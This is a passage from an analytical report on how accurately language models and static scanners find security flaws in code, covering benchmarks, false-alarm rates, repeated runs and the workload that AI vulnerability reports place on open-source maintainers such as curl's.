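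The agents did better on flaws where untrusted data reaches a dangerous operation. On cross-site scripting, DeepSeek-V3.2 judged 69% of the pairs correctly. On access control, the category closest to the invoice problem, none of the three models got more than 20% right. These categories are small, but the pattern fits Semgrep's trouble with missing ownership checks. Access to the whole repository lets a model find out whether a check exists, but the model must still infer that one is needed.

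### Airbnb's test on its own vulnerabilities

All these tests use public vulnerabilities, which models may have seen in training and which may not resemble those in a company's own code. In *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026), two researchers at Airbnb, tested agents on private code instead. They started from flaws that outside researchers, hired testers or Airbnb engineers had reported and that the company had confirmed and fixed. Missing or faulty authorization was so common among these flaws that they sampled it separately.

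They used these flaws in two kinds of task. In one, the agent reviewed the pull request (a proposed set of changes to the code) that had introduced the flaw. They used a model to identify the likely pull request, and one researcher confirmed it by hand. They excluded flaws introduced over several pull requests, which left 40 cases.

In the other task, the agent searched the repository as it stood just before the fix. A model first checked that the flaw was detectable in this version and no longer detectable after the fix, which left 49 cases. This filter may favour flaws that are easy for models to recognise. The agent could read the entire repository but also received a list of files to audit, so it did not have to choose where to start.

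The agent could read files, list folders and search for file names, and it had up to 60 turns. It wasn't told whether the code contained a flaw. GPT-5.5 then read the agent's findings and the original report, and judged whether acting on the findings would have substantially mitigated the known flaw.

The researchers also tried to improve each prompt once. They gave GPT-5.5 the records of missed cases, along with descriptions of the missed flaws, and asked it to suggest changes. The table shows the share of known flaws found before and after this tuning, with 95% intervals for the later figures:

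| Model | Pull requests, before | Pull requests, after | Repositories, before | Repositories, after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 52% | 57% (42–72) | 61% | 67% (53–79) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32% | 30% (18–45) | 71% | 69% (56–81) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18% | 18% (9–32) | 37% | 45% (32–59) |

The tuning made little difference. With it, GPT-5.5 found two more flaws out of 40 on pull requests, and Sonnet 4.6 did slightly worse in both tasks. The small gains could come from overfitting, because the researchers tuned and tested the prompts on the same cases, or from chance, because they ran each configuration only once. After correcting for multiple comparisons, the researchers found only one clear difference, between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on pull requests. The figures don't show that Sonnet 4.6 is better than GPT-5.5 at searching repositories.

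The recorded steps help explain the results. On average, Sonnet 4.6 used its tools 25 times per pull request, GPT-5.5 used them 11 times and Opus 4.7 used them 6 times. In 12 of the 40 cases, Opus 4.7 reported that it had found nothing without opening a single file. All three models used their tools about twice as often in the repository task, where the prompt required a full audit.

Sonnet 4.6 searched widely but sometimes failed to recognise that the code it read was flawed. In one case, it and GPT-5.5 both read code that bypassed an authorization check. Sonnet 4.6 called the code unconventional programming, while GPT-5.5 recognised that anyone could use it to trigger a privileged operation on behalf of any user. In the repository task, GPT-5.5 tended to read irrelevant files. Three times, it read a file containing a well-known unsafe library call and reported nothing.

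The two tasks also had different prompts, which probably accounts for part of the gap between them. The pull request prompt limited the agent's reports to newly introduced flaws and excluded theoretical ones. When GPT-5.5 or Sonnet 4.6 missed a flaw in that task, it reported nothing in 74% of cases. Some misses may therefore be due to the caution Airbnb asked for rather than an inability to see the flaw.

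Some of the flaws that all three models consistently missed depended on facts outside the repository. An agent needs a current list of known vulnerabilities to recognise a vulnerable library version, and it may not recognise that a page reveals internal data unless it knows which fields the company considers internal.

The judge is a weak point. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri did not check its decisions against those of human experts at a large scale, and its decisions were inconclusive in seven of Sonnet 4.6's pull-request cases. GPT-5.5 also judged its own findings, which may have favoured it. If the judge gave more credit to findings written as attacks than to the same findings written as comments on code quality, part of GPT-5.5's lead would come from writing style.

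More importantly, the study did not measure false alarms. Every case contained a known flaw, and the researchers did not score any other findings. In the nine repository cases where Sonnet 4.6 missed the flaw, it reported an average of five other problems. The researchers consider this the right behaviour for an agent that scans a repository, since the findings looked specific and could be genuine, but nobody established how many were. An agent that lists more problems also has more chances of including the known one. Without a false alarm rate, the 57% and 69% cannot be converted into net scores or compared with results on pairs.

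### Rediscovering 95 flaws with small models

*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) measures the same ability on public code, with repeated runs. It comes from AISLE, a company that sells an AI-based vulnerability finder and lists 287 CVEs as its own discoveries. The benchmark uses 95 of these, from eight projects including OpenSSL and the download tool curl, to test whether ten small, inexpensive models can find them again when run in a deliberately simple system.

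The system gave a model between one and seven files that included the flaw, typically about 900 lines in total. The model listed possible flaws, then three more rounds of review and a final decision removed the weak ones. A larger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, counted a finding as correct only if it matched the known flaw's location, cause, conditions and effect.

The best model, GPT-5.6 Luna, found 65 of the 95 flaws (68%) in four runs. Repetition was important for every model, since a single run found on average only about two thirds of the flaws that the same model found in four. Using different models helped a little more than repeating one. One run from each of the four best models would be expected to find 68 flaws. Twelve runs spread over three cheap models found 70 flaws for $66, whereas four runs of GPT-5.6 Luna cost $128.

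The median model found 81% of the flaws in JavaScript, 63% in PHP and 31% in C. Simecek and colleagues suggest that the relevant code in web applications is usually in the files the model receives, while flaws in large C programs depend on conditions that build up over many function calls.

They also tried adding a short briefing on each component, prepared by a model that could search the rest of the repository. This raised the overall share of flaws found from 52% to 54%, which could be due to chance, and increased the number of findings by a quarter. As in JitVul, more context did not always improve results.

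The 68% overstates how well such a system would do on its own, because the models were given the right files. AISLE's own AI system originally found all 95 flaws, so the benchmark leaves out flaws that such systems tend to miss. The CVEs are public, so some models may have seen them in training. Every case contained a flaw, so there is again no false alarm rate. The models produced three to four distinct findings for each known flaw they found, but nobody checked whether the other findings were real.

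### Flaws that nobody knew about

Finding a previously unknown flaw is strong evidence of a model's ability, because the flaw can't have been in its training data as a known vulnerability. The best-documented discoveries of 2026 come from Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview. In April, Anthropic announced that the model had found thousands of such flaws, nearly all without human guidance, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

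In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the model first ranked a project's files by how likely they were to contain interesting flaws. Separate agents then started on different files, beginning with the most promising. Each agent read code, identified possible flaws and ran the program to test them. At the end, another agent checked whether each reported flaw was real and important.

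One discovery was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that allowed an outsider to crash the machine. Rules about dangerous functions would not find this flaw, which was in the way the system records which parts of a network transmission have arrived. The code checked the end of a reported range but not its start. This omission mattered because OpenBSD compared these numbers in a way that gave contradictory answers for extreme values. A number could therefore count as both low and high at once, the seemingly impossible condition required for the worst consequence.

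Another flaw, in the video library FFmpeg, had existed for 16 years despite heavy automated testing. It arose because a value that meant "no owner" could also occur as a real identification number. Carlini and colleagues rated it less serious because an attacker would probably struggle to do more than crash the program.

These two cases are convincing because others can check the public details. The evidence for the thousands of other flaws is mostly Anthropic's own count, and developers had fixed fewer than 1% of them at the time of publication. Outside experts reviewed 198 of the reports and gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases. That supports the ratings, but it doesn't measure how many of all the flaws the agents suspected were false alarms.

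### Finding flaws and clearing code

Differences between the models partly explain why these discoveries seem at odds with the poor results on pairs. Nobody has published PrimeVul results for Mythos Preview, which may well be better at both tasks. A model could also find important unknown flaws and still be an unreliable reviewer, because when searching it can try many times and keep only the flaws it can confirm.

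Suppose that each run has a probability *q* of finding a particular flaw. If the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* runs finds it is

1 − (1 − *q*)*ᵏ*

How capable a model looks depends on how many times it is run. If a single run has a 1% chance of finding a flaw (*q* = 1%), 300 runs have a 95% chance of finding it at least once, but a reviewer who runs the same model once would approve the flawed code 99 times out of 100.

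Anthropic's search for flaws in OpenBSD took about a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. Real runs are also less independent than the formula assumes, since models tend to miss the same flaws repeatedly. In HoF-Bench, 40 runs by ten models with the added briefing still missed 11 of the 95 flaws.

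Repeating a review does not solve the problem by itself, because false alarms accumulate too. If each run has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a sound function, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 runs is 64%. A majority vote would remove most of these false alarms, but it would also discard a flaw that only one run in a hundred finds. A reviewer can avoid this tradeoff when it can test suspected flaws, for example by running the program. Memory flaws like those in OpenBSD and FFmpeg are especially easy to confirm this way.

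A model searching for flaws can also choose where to look and stop when it has found enough. The search succeeds if it finds several dozen real flaws, however many others remain. A reviewer has to judge whatever code the generator has written, and each time it clears a piece of code, it is claiming that the code has no security flaws. The pairs test those claims directly.

The *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (2026) tests both abilities on whole repositories, using 500 real vulnerabilities. An agent receives only the type of weakness and must name the affected files, without the list of suspects that the Airbnb and AISLE tests provided. The best of 27 models had an F1 of 0.229. For 38.4% of the flaws, no model gave a correct location. Some models that were good at finding vulnerable files still reported problems that the evidence did not support in the fixed repositories.

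A clean review also becomes less reliable with time. Livshits notes that next year's models may find flaws in code that passes review by today's, and that an attacker may already have a stronger model or more computing power than the defender. A model found the OpenBSD flaw after 27 years of review had missed it.

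## False alarms and the confirmation of findings

Someone has to check every piece of code that a reviewer flags. The share of that work that is wasted depends on how common flaws are in the code as well as on the reviewer's accuracy.

### How the base rate changes precision

In the test by Ding and colleagues, StarCoder2 caught 10.4% of PrimeVul's 695 vulnerable functions and wrongly flagged at most 0.5% of the 25,216 functions without vulnerabilities. Those rates amount to 72 true alarms and up to 126 false ones, a precision of about 36%.

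Suppose the same reviewer reads 1,000 pieces of generated code, 400 of them vulnerable. That share is roughly what Kadam reports for tasks in SusVibes, and probably higher than in everyday code. If its error rates stay the same, the reviewer flags 42 vulnerable pieces and 3 sound ones. Its precision is now 93%, and developers would find its warnings very reliable. But it misses 358 of the 400 vulnerable pieces, almost nine in ten. Of the 955 pieces it clears, 37% are vulnerable, only slightly less than the 40% before the review.

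The general rule is easiest to write with odds, the number of vulnerable pieces for each sound one:

odds after a flag = odds before the review · (recall / false alarm rate)

For StarCoder2, the fraction on the right is 10.4 / 0.5, or about 21. A flag therefore multiplies the odds by 21, whatever the base rate. In PrimeVul they start at about 1 to 36, and in the generated code at 2 to 3. The table adds the invented reviewer from the first section and Claude Opus 4.8, with the rates it had on Cichoń and Dmitruk's pooled pairs:

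| Reviewer | Recall | False alarm rate | Odds multiplied by | Precision at PrimeVul's base rate (2.7%) | Precision at a base rate of 40% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| StarCoder2 | 10.4% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 36% | 93% |
| Invented reviewer | 80% | 10% | 8.0 | 18% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 71.0% | 55.2% | 1.3 | 3% | 46% |

The last row is too pessimistic for ordinary code, because Opus 4.8's false alarm rate was measured on newly repaired functions. But at those rates, it would flag 615 of the 1,000 generated pieces, and a flag would raise the chance of a flaw only from 40% to 46%, which would barely help a developer choose which pieces to read.

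The base rate also falls as a project repairs its flaws. A larger share of the findings will therefore be false alarms on the tenth scan than on the first, even if the reviewer's recall and false alarm rate stay the same.

### What repeated runs add

In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, security researcher Heelan (2025) measured how repeated runs affect recall and false alarms. The test used a flaw that Heelan had found by hand in ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. During login, the code can release the memory that holds a user's record and then use that memory again.

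OpenAI's o3 received about 3,300 lines of code containing a flaw and everything needed to recognise it. The prompt named the type of flaw to look for and urged the model to report nothing rather than something false. In 100 runs, o3 reported the flaw 8 times and reported no flaw 66 times. Heelan counted another 28 reports as false. These counts total 102, so either a few runs produced more than one report or one of the counts is slightly off. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 never found it.

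If the runs are independent, o3's rates give the following:

| Runs | Chance of at least one correct report | Expected correct reports | Expected false reports |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 8% | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 57% | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| 40 | 96% | 3.2 | 11.2 |

The ratio of correct to false reports is the same in every row, but more runs can still mean more false alarms to check for each real flaw. The correct reports all describe the same flaw, while the false ones may describe different things, so 40 runs could turn up one real flaw and 11 separate false alarms. There would be fewer separate false alarms if some of the false reports repeated one another, but Heelan's counts don't show how often they did.

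Heelan then gave o3 about 12,000 lines of code, and it found the known flaw in one of 100 runs. Its other reports included a similar, previously unknown flaw in the code that logs a user off. Heelan put the ratio of useful reports to noise at about 1 to 50.

The report on the new flaw also showed that Heelan's proposed repair for the first one was inadequate, because two connections can share a session and one may still be using the record when the other releases it. Some of o3's earlier reports contained the same mistake, and others were correct on this point. Heelan doubted that anyone would have read all of them carefully enough to notice, because so many were false.

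Later models find far more, although the evidence comes from different tests. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks in early 2026, and that Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated 14 of them as highly severe. In HoF-Bench, even a small model found most of the known flaws in four runs. Neither result comes with a false alarm rate.

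Better models can also stop finding flaws in a program that still has some. On 24 August 2026, Daniel Stenberg, the founder of curl, wrote that Claude Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that OpenAI's Codex Security listed no findings. AISLE then ran its own system and sent 29 reports, six of which led to CVEs, according to Fort (2026) in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*. Fort's company sells that system, but readers can check Stenberg's statements in his public posts.

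### Asking another model

The cheapest way to check a finding is to prompt a second model to argue against it. ZeroPath's test on the PrimeVul pairs is one of the few that measured the effect. The second model did not reduce recall on average, but it increased false alarms on fixed functions and made the verdicts less stable.

A second model can't supply facts that neither model has. If told to challenge a finding about the invoice function, it might argue that the calling code must check who owns the invoice, which is plausible but wrong if the calling code doesn't. Models can also reject their own correct findings. In one run of Semgrep's test on the OpenBSD flaw, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned all three elements of the flaw and then concluded that the code was safe.

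Filtering a scanner's warnings is easier because the scanner has already identified a location and a suspected type of flaw. In the study by Li and colleagues, Codex rejected 704 of the 829 CodeQL warnings it judged. Used as a filter, it would have left developers with 85% fewer warnings to read.

Even so, such a filter could lose many real flaws. The researchers disagreed with 6% of the Codex judgments they checked. If Codex was wrong about 6% of the warnings it rejected, it discarded about 42 real flaws while keeping at most 125. The number discarded could be higher or lower, because the 6% combines accepted and rejected warnings from all the tools in the study. But when most warnings are false, the filter rejects many warnings, so even a small error rate among them can remove a substantial share of the real flaws.

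### A working test

Running the program gives firmer evidence than another opinion. For the invoice function, a tester would create two customers, log in as one and request the other's invoice. If the invoice arrives, the access check is missing. For a memory flaw, the tester would supply an input and either watch for a crash or use a tool that reports invalid memory access.

*Xint's False Positive Rate* (Leano, 2026) describes how researchers at the security company Theori tried to write a working demonstration for each of the most severe findings from Xint, the company's code scanner. They succeeded for 14 of 17 findings in OpenSSL, 17 of 21 in the document program Ghostscript and 21 of 27 in the database Postgres. They failed for 13 of the 65 findings, or 20%. Each attempt usually took 15 to 20 minutes, because the scanner's reports already included the conditions that trigger the flaw.

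These are a vendor's own results, and they cover only the most severe findings. In OpenSSL, the test covered 17 of the 411 possible flaws Xint had reported. Leano acknowledges that false alarms may be more or less common among less severe findings.

Findings without a demonstration also count as false in the 20% figure, although a failed attempt to demonstrate a flaw is much weaker evidence than a successful one. Semgrep warns that a team that keeps only exploitable findings will discard real vulnerabilities. The flaw that o3 found in ksmbd could easily be lost this way, because it appears only when two connections act at nearly the same moment, and a test could run many times without hitting that moment. Other flaws may need a device or configuration that the tester doesn't have.

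A successful test can also mislead, because the program's owner may allow the behavior that the test demonstrates. For example, the invoice test would succeed on a public register of government spending, where anyone may read every record.

In November 2026, curl's maintainers ran into this problem on a larger scale. They had enrolled in Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that scans open-source projects and sends the results to those who ask for them. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that the first delivery announced 45 vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs. Each report came with material for reproducing the problem. The maintainers assessed the 45 supposed vulnerabilities as follows:

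| Maintainers' verdict | Reports | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The reports correctly identified a defect in 41 of 45 cases (91%) and a vulnerability in 11%. Only one report was completely wrong, and its suggested change would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

The 11% was lower than it might have been for two reasons. The curl project had recently raised its threshold for calling something a low-severity vulnerability, and Stenberg says this affected the verdicts. The project had also confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by then, so other people and tools had probably already reported many of the easier ones. Neither reason explains why the scanner presented so many ordinary bugs as security flaws. On average, about 43% of all vulnerability reports to curl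 earlier in the year were ordinary bugs.

### A human check

Anthropic relies on people to check findings from Project Glasswing, a programme it began in April 2026 to find flaws in important software. Six outside security firms reproduce findings in open-source projects, judge whether they are real and write reports for the maintainers. By 2 November, these firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 6,009 (94.2%), according to Anthropic (2026).

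Anthropic's 94.2% and curl's 11% measure different things. Anthropic counts a finding as confirmed even if someone had already reported it, or if the maintainer won't fix it because the affected code is normally unreachable. Its figure is therefore more comparable to the 91% of curl reports that identified some defect. The samples also differ. The firms prioritize findings of high and critical severity, whereas the scanner rated 44 of the 45 curl reports as low severity, and no firm had to approve the curl reports first.

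The 94.2% also can't be applied to everything the models found. The firms had reviewed only 17% of 37,966 candidates, as KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out, and they hadn't picked that 17% at random.

Maintainers also differ from the models on severity. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, looked at published findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The outside experts in Anthropic's April test agreed with the model far more often than the maintainers did. Maintainers know better how people use their software, though they may also have reasons to play a flaw down.

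People also wrongly reject findings, but nobody has measured how often. Anthropic says its partner firms may have misjudged findings in either direction. Some rejections result from policy. When curl raised its threshold for vulnerabilities, problems that it might once have published counted as ordinary bugs.

Stenberg puts human review at hours to days per report in the slides for his October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), far more than Xint's 15 to 20 minutes. The maintainer has to understand the problem and decide whether it matters for security, as well as reproduce it. Better reports take longer to review, because a maintainer can quickly dismiss an invented one. Once the team has confirmed a flaw, repairing it is usually quick.

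During 2025, curl received a flood of reports describing functions that didn't exist and crashes that had never happened. The project stopped paying for reports on 1 February 2026. In explaining why, Stenberg recalled that in earlier years more than 15% of submissions had turned out to be vulnerabilities. By October, in *ignore the slop* (2026), he called the reports typically accurate, though much too wordy, and argued that ignoring them would leave curl's users exposed.

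More accurate reports didn't reduce the workload. After about four months of what Stenberg (2026) calls huge pressure, curl's maintainers rested in the summer and postponed a release by two weeks. Since 26 October, according to KIberblick, curl has accepted reports of low and medium severity only as public issues, where anyone can help assess them.

### The repair backlog

Anthropic publishes a ledger of findings that it has reported or plans to report to maintainers. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critical review by a company that sells vulnerability data, examined the version of 2 November. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives the breakdown of its 7,349 entries:

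| Status in the ledger | Entries |
|---|---:|
| Marked as fixed | 217 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

The ledger tracks repairs, and it marks only about 4% of the reported findings as fixed. The other 96% aren't necessarily false alarms, because a serious flaw that a maintainer hasn't yet fixed has the same status as a mistaken report that nobody has opened. The ledger also doesn't prove that the 4,866 findings are real. Poireault describes them as validated, but Anthropic sent well over half of the reported findings directly to maintainers without an outside check, and warns that these may include false positives.

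The duplicates and withdrawals are poor evidence of false alarms, although VulnCheck argues that they cast doubt on the 94.2%. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in the ledger as a finding that describes the same bug as another of Anthropic's findings. An entry can be withdrawn because the finding was wrong, but also because someone else had already reported the bug or because Anthropic edited the details.

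Duplicates add to the maintainers' work. In early October, Anthropic said it had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to projects that had asked for them. A month later, its total for direct reports had fallen to 3,225 because it had stopped counting many duplicates and some reports it had withdrawn.

The pace of repair also looks different depending on the count. VulnCheck notes that the number of entries marked as fixed rose by only 15 between early September and November, from 202 to 217. Anthropic's dashboard has a broader count, which includes every reported finding for which the maintainers have since released a fix, whether or not they answered the report:

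| 2026 | Reported to maintainers | Fixed, broader count | Share fixed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 22 May | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| 2 November | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

The May figures come from Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. In September, Garrity recorded 421 fixes using the same count, so maintainers had released about 200 more in two months. Repairs were continuing, although they would appear to have stalled from the ledger alone. But the number of reported flaws without a fix tripled between May and November, from about 1,500 to about 4,460.

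Checking findings before reporting them takes some of the work off maintainers. KIberblick, which runs a small search of its own, rechecks every finding and attaches reproducible evidence. It says that projects have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it has reported, though maintainers also had more time for each report because there were so few, spread over 15 projects. OSS Scanner instead sends unreviewed findings to projects that opt in, as Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*. For curl, some of the suggested patches were almost exactly right, but for most bugs a person still had to analyse the report and write the fix. Two weeks after curl received the findings, 11 of the reported bugs were still open, and Stenberg was considering whether curl should stay in the programme.

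## Models reviewing code that a model wrote

Almost all the results so far come from code that people wrote, much of it old and in C. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) surveyed papers that leading software engineering venues published in 2025. Eighteen of the 24 papers on finding or repairing vulnerabilities used only C or C++, while eight of the nine on generated code included Python.

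Results on old C functions may not carry over to generated code, where reviewers could be more or less accurate. Python and JavaScript manage memory automatically, so a reviewer needs to look less for memory flaws and more for injection, badly stored passwords and missing checks. A generated program is often short enough to read whole, which helps, but it may have no project around it, so the reviewer has to guess who will run it and on what data. False alarm rates measured on newly repaired functions may overstate the rate on generated code, and precision will be higher if that code is more often flawed.

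Generated code also has no CVE record or later fix to show which programs were vulnerable. Researchers have to determine this themselves, using a solver, attack tests, human experts or another model, and their choice of method strongly affects the results.

### Flaws proved by a solver

In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026), the founders of Cobalt AI, tested generated code with COBALT, a solver-based analysis tool. They wrote 500 prompts, 100 each on memory allocation, integer arithmetic, authentication, cryptography and input handling. One prompt asks for a C function that reads *n* integers and returns them as a newly allocated array. Seven models answered every prompt, producing 3,500 programs.

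COBALT first searches a program for suspicious patterns. Where it can, it then turns the suspected danger into an arithmetic condition and passes it to Z3, a solver that looks for values satisfying the condition. All seven models wrote lines like this one:

```c
int* buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
```

The line reserves memory for *n* integers of four bytes each. If the computer calculates the product in 32 bits, a result of 2³² or more wraps around and starts again from zero. Z3 therefore looks for an *n* that makes the product smaller than *n* itself, such as 2³⁰ + 1:

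4 · (2³⁰ + 1) = 2³² + 4, which wraps around to 4

The program would reserve four bytes and then try to store more than a billion integers there.

COBALT reported a flaw in 55.8% of the programs. The rates were 62.4% for GPT-4o, 60.6% for Llama 4 Scout, 58.4% for Llama 3.3 70B, 57.8% for Mistral Large, 54.0% for GPT-4.1, 49.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 48.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Of the five areas, integer arithmetic had the highest rate (87%) and cryptography the lowest (25%).

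Z3 found a dangerous value for 1,055 of the findings. Blain and Noiseux call these flaws proven exploitable, which overstates the result. The solver proves that an overflow can happen under its assumptions, but not that an outsider can choose *n*. On a 64-bit computer, C normally calculates this product in 64 bits, so the value above causes no overflow. The researchers wrote demonstrations for seven selected findings, and six worked, but a sample that small and selective is weak evidence about the other thousand.

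### Models reviewing their own flawed programs

For their self-review test, Blain and Noiseux used an earlier set of 50 prompts and five models. Z3 had proved a flaw in 90 of the 250 resulting programs. They asked the models that had written these 90 programs to review them for security. One review timed out, leaving 89.

| Model | Its programs with a reported flaw | Proven-vulnerable programs it reviewed | Recognised as vulnerable |
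|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral Large | 66% | 17 | 17 (100%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68% | 17 | 14 (82%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60% | 18 | 14 (78%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64% | 19 | 13 (68%) |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 18 | 12 (67%) |
| All | 64.8% | 89 | 70 (78.7%) |

The total is similar to the 69.9% that Sun and colleagues measured when agents reviewed their own vulnerable code. It has the same weakness, because Blain and Noiseux report no reviews of sound programs. Mistral Large scored 100%, but so would a reviewer that flags everything. The model may have recognized all 17 flaws, or it may flag most code as vulnerable, as GPT-5.2 did in Cichoń and Dmitruk's test.

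The count also doesn't show whether a model noticed the proven flaw or objected to something else. Both problems can only make the models look better, so the miss rate of 21% is probably too low. With 17 to 19 programs per model, most differences between models could be due to chance.

Blain and Noiseux also told the models generating the code to follow security best practices and guard against integer overflow. This lowered the share of flawed programs only from 64.8% to 60.8%. The share fell by 12 points for Mistral Large, 8 for GPT-4o and 2 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed the same for Gemini, and rose by 2 points for Llama. In a separate review, models apparently use knowledge that such an instruction does not get them to use when writing code.

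*SPLASH* (2026) describes a reviewer in which a model reads the finished program under two prompts, one asking for a security review and the other for a style review. The system measures how probable the model finds each token under each prompt, and flags a suspected flaw where tokens become less probable only under the security prompt.

### Why CodeQL found none of the 90

CodeQL reported nothing in any of the 90 programs with a proven flaw, 68 of them in C and 22 in Python. The other scanners flagged two of the programs, but only because those two also called a C function known to be risky.

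The choice of flaws largely explains this result. A solver is good at arithmetic, so the flaws it can prove are mostly integer overflows. CodeQL mostly looks for untrusted data that reaches a dangerous operation, and a lone function with a parameter *n* contains no source of untrusted data. Blain and Noiseux ran CodeQL only on the proven flaws, so they did not test it on the injection flaws that COBALT had reported by pattern matching alone.

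Other tests of scanners on generated code gave very different results. Firouzi and Ghafari's team labelled 1,080 Python programs by hand, checking each only for the weakness its task was likely to provoke. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) tested the scanners Semgrep and Bandit on programs from three models. Its task collections include SecEvalPlus, which has security tests for each task, and RiskyPy, which contains only tasks where a scanner had flagged a trial solution.

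| Generated programs | How researchers identified the flaws | Scanner | Recall |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Blain and Noiseux | Solver | CodeQL | 0% |
| SecEvalPlus | Security tests | Semgrep and Bandit | 4–6% |
| Firouzi and Ghafari | Human reviewers | CodeQL | 34% |
| Firouzi and Ghafari | Human reviewers | Semgrep | 54% |
| RiskyPy | Model as judge | Semgrep and Bandit | 80–94% |

Scanners catch anywhere from almost none to nearly all of the flaws in generated code, depending on the tasks. High recall can be misleading, however, when a test includes no sound programs. Among the working programs by DeepSeek-V4.1-flash on RiskyPy, the scanners flagged 94% of the insecure ones, but the published figures imply that they also flagged about 86% of the sound ones.

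The false alarm rates calculated from Firouzi and Ghafari's figures are about 11% for CodeQL and 32% for Semgrep. Both scanners therefore flagged vulnerable programs clearly more often than sound ones, unlike in Tang and colleagues' test of old C and C++ projects. For scanners at least, results on newly repaired C code seem to understate accuracy on generated Python.

### A model as judge

Labelling a thousand programs by hand is slow, so many researchers let a model decide which generated programs are vulnerable. In *Security of LLM-generated Code*, Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026) checked 567 Python programs, 81 from each of seven tools, for 12 types of weakness. CodeQL found no instances of six of these, so the researchers asked GPT-4o to look for those six. CodeQL reported 559 flaws and GPT-4o reported 436.

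The study can't show how often CodeQL and GPT-4o agree, because it takes each type of flaw from only one of them. But one result suggests they disagree strongly. CodeQL found no flaws of six types, although it has queries for three of them, including SQL injection. GPT-4o reported 80 flaws of those three types. Either the queries didn't work on such short programs or many of GPT-4o's reports were wrong. Morkonda and colleagues checked the reported flaws by hand and removed duplicates, but they don't say how many findings they rejected, and they didn't check the code GPT-4o had cleared.

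GPT-4o was also one of the seven generators, so some of the code it reviewed was its own. It reported 60 flaws in that code, and between 53 and 69 in the code from each of the other tools. These counts give no sign that it reviewed its own code more leniently, though they would not include flaws that it can neither avoid when writing code nor recognise when reviewing it.

The definition of a flaw also affects the totals. About a quarter of the 995 reports concern web programs that start in debug mode, which is dangerous on a public server but normal on a developer's own computer.

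In *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, Kahn and Hastings (2026) relied entirely on a model to review the code. ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Gemini each wrote three scripts that an office worker might want, for collecting product data from websites, sending emails and sorting files. Claude Code then reviewed each script, with instructions to list no more than five vulnerabilities. It produced 45 findings for the nine scripts, so it must have listed five for each.

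Kahn and Hastings conclude that every script was exploitable and that no generator was safer than the others. The comparison between generators is weak because every script reached a limit that hides any difference in the number of flaws. The claim that every script was exploitable depends on Claude Code being right, and nobody checked its findings by hand or ran a scanner. Its list of 17 flaws, with duplicates merged, includes unused code and a missing timeout for web requests, which many developers would call ordinary bugs. The test also doesn't show whether Claude Code would ever have cleared a script.

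Lunghi and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-5.1, against two software engineering experts, who independently labelled 50 of the RiskyPy programs as secure or insecure. GPT-5.1's labels matched one expert's on 74% of the programs and the other's on 72%, while the experts agreed with each other on only 66%. One expert labelled 30 programs secure and the other only 17. On the 33 programs where the experts agreed, GPT-5.1 gave the same label 85% of the time.

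A model judge can agree with experts about as well as they agree with each other, but partly because the experts disagree so much. People agree far more when the question is narrower. Firouzi and Ghafari's two reviewers, who looked for one named weakness per program, scored 0.94 for agreement, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The two experts who looked for any exploitable flaw scored 0.36 on the same scale.

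Models also do better on narrow questions. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), a model only had to decide whether a finding matched a known flaw, and it agreed with human experts in 48 of 50 cases.

An attack test avoids much of this uncertainty when one is possible. The benchmark in the *SecCodeBench-V2 Technical Report* (2026) uses attack tests for flaws such as SQL injection and memory errors. For weak cryptography, hard-coded passwords and leaked information, where tests are often inconclusive, it has several models vote on the verdict. Voting reduces random errors but not errors that the models share.

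### Reviewing code before it is finished

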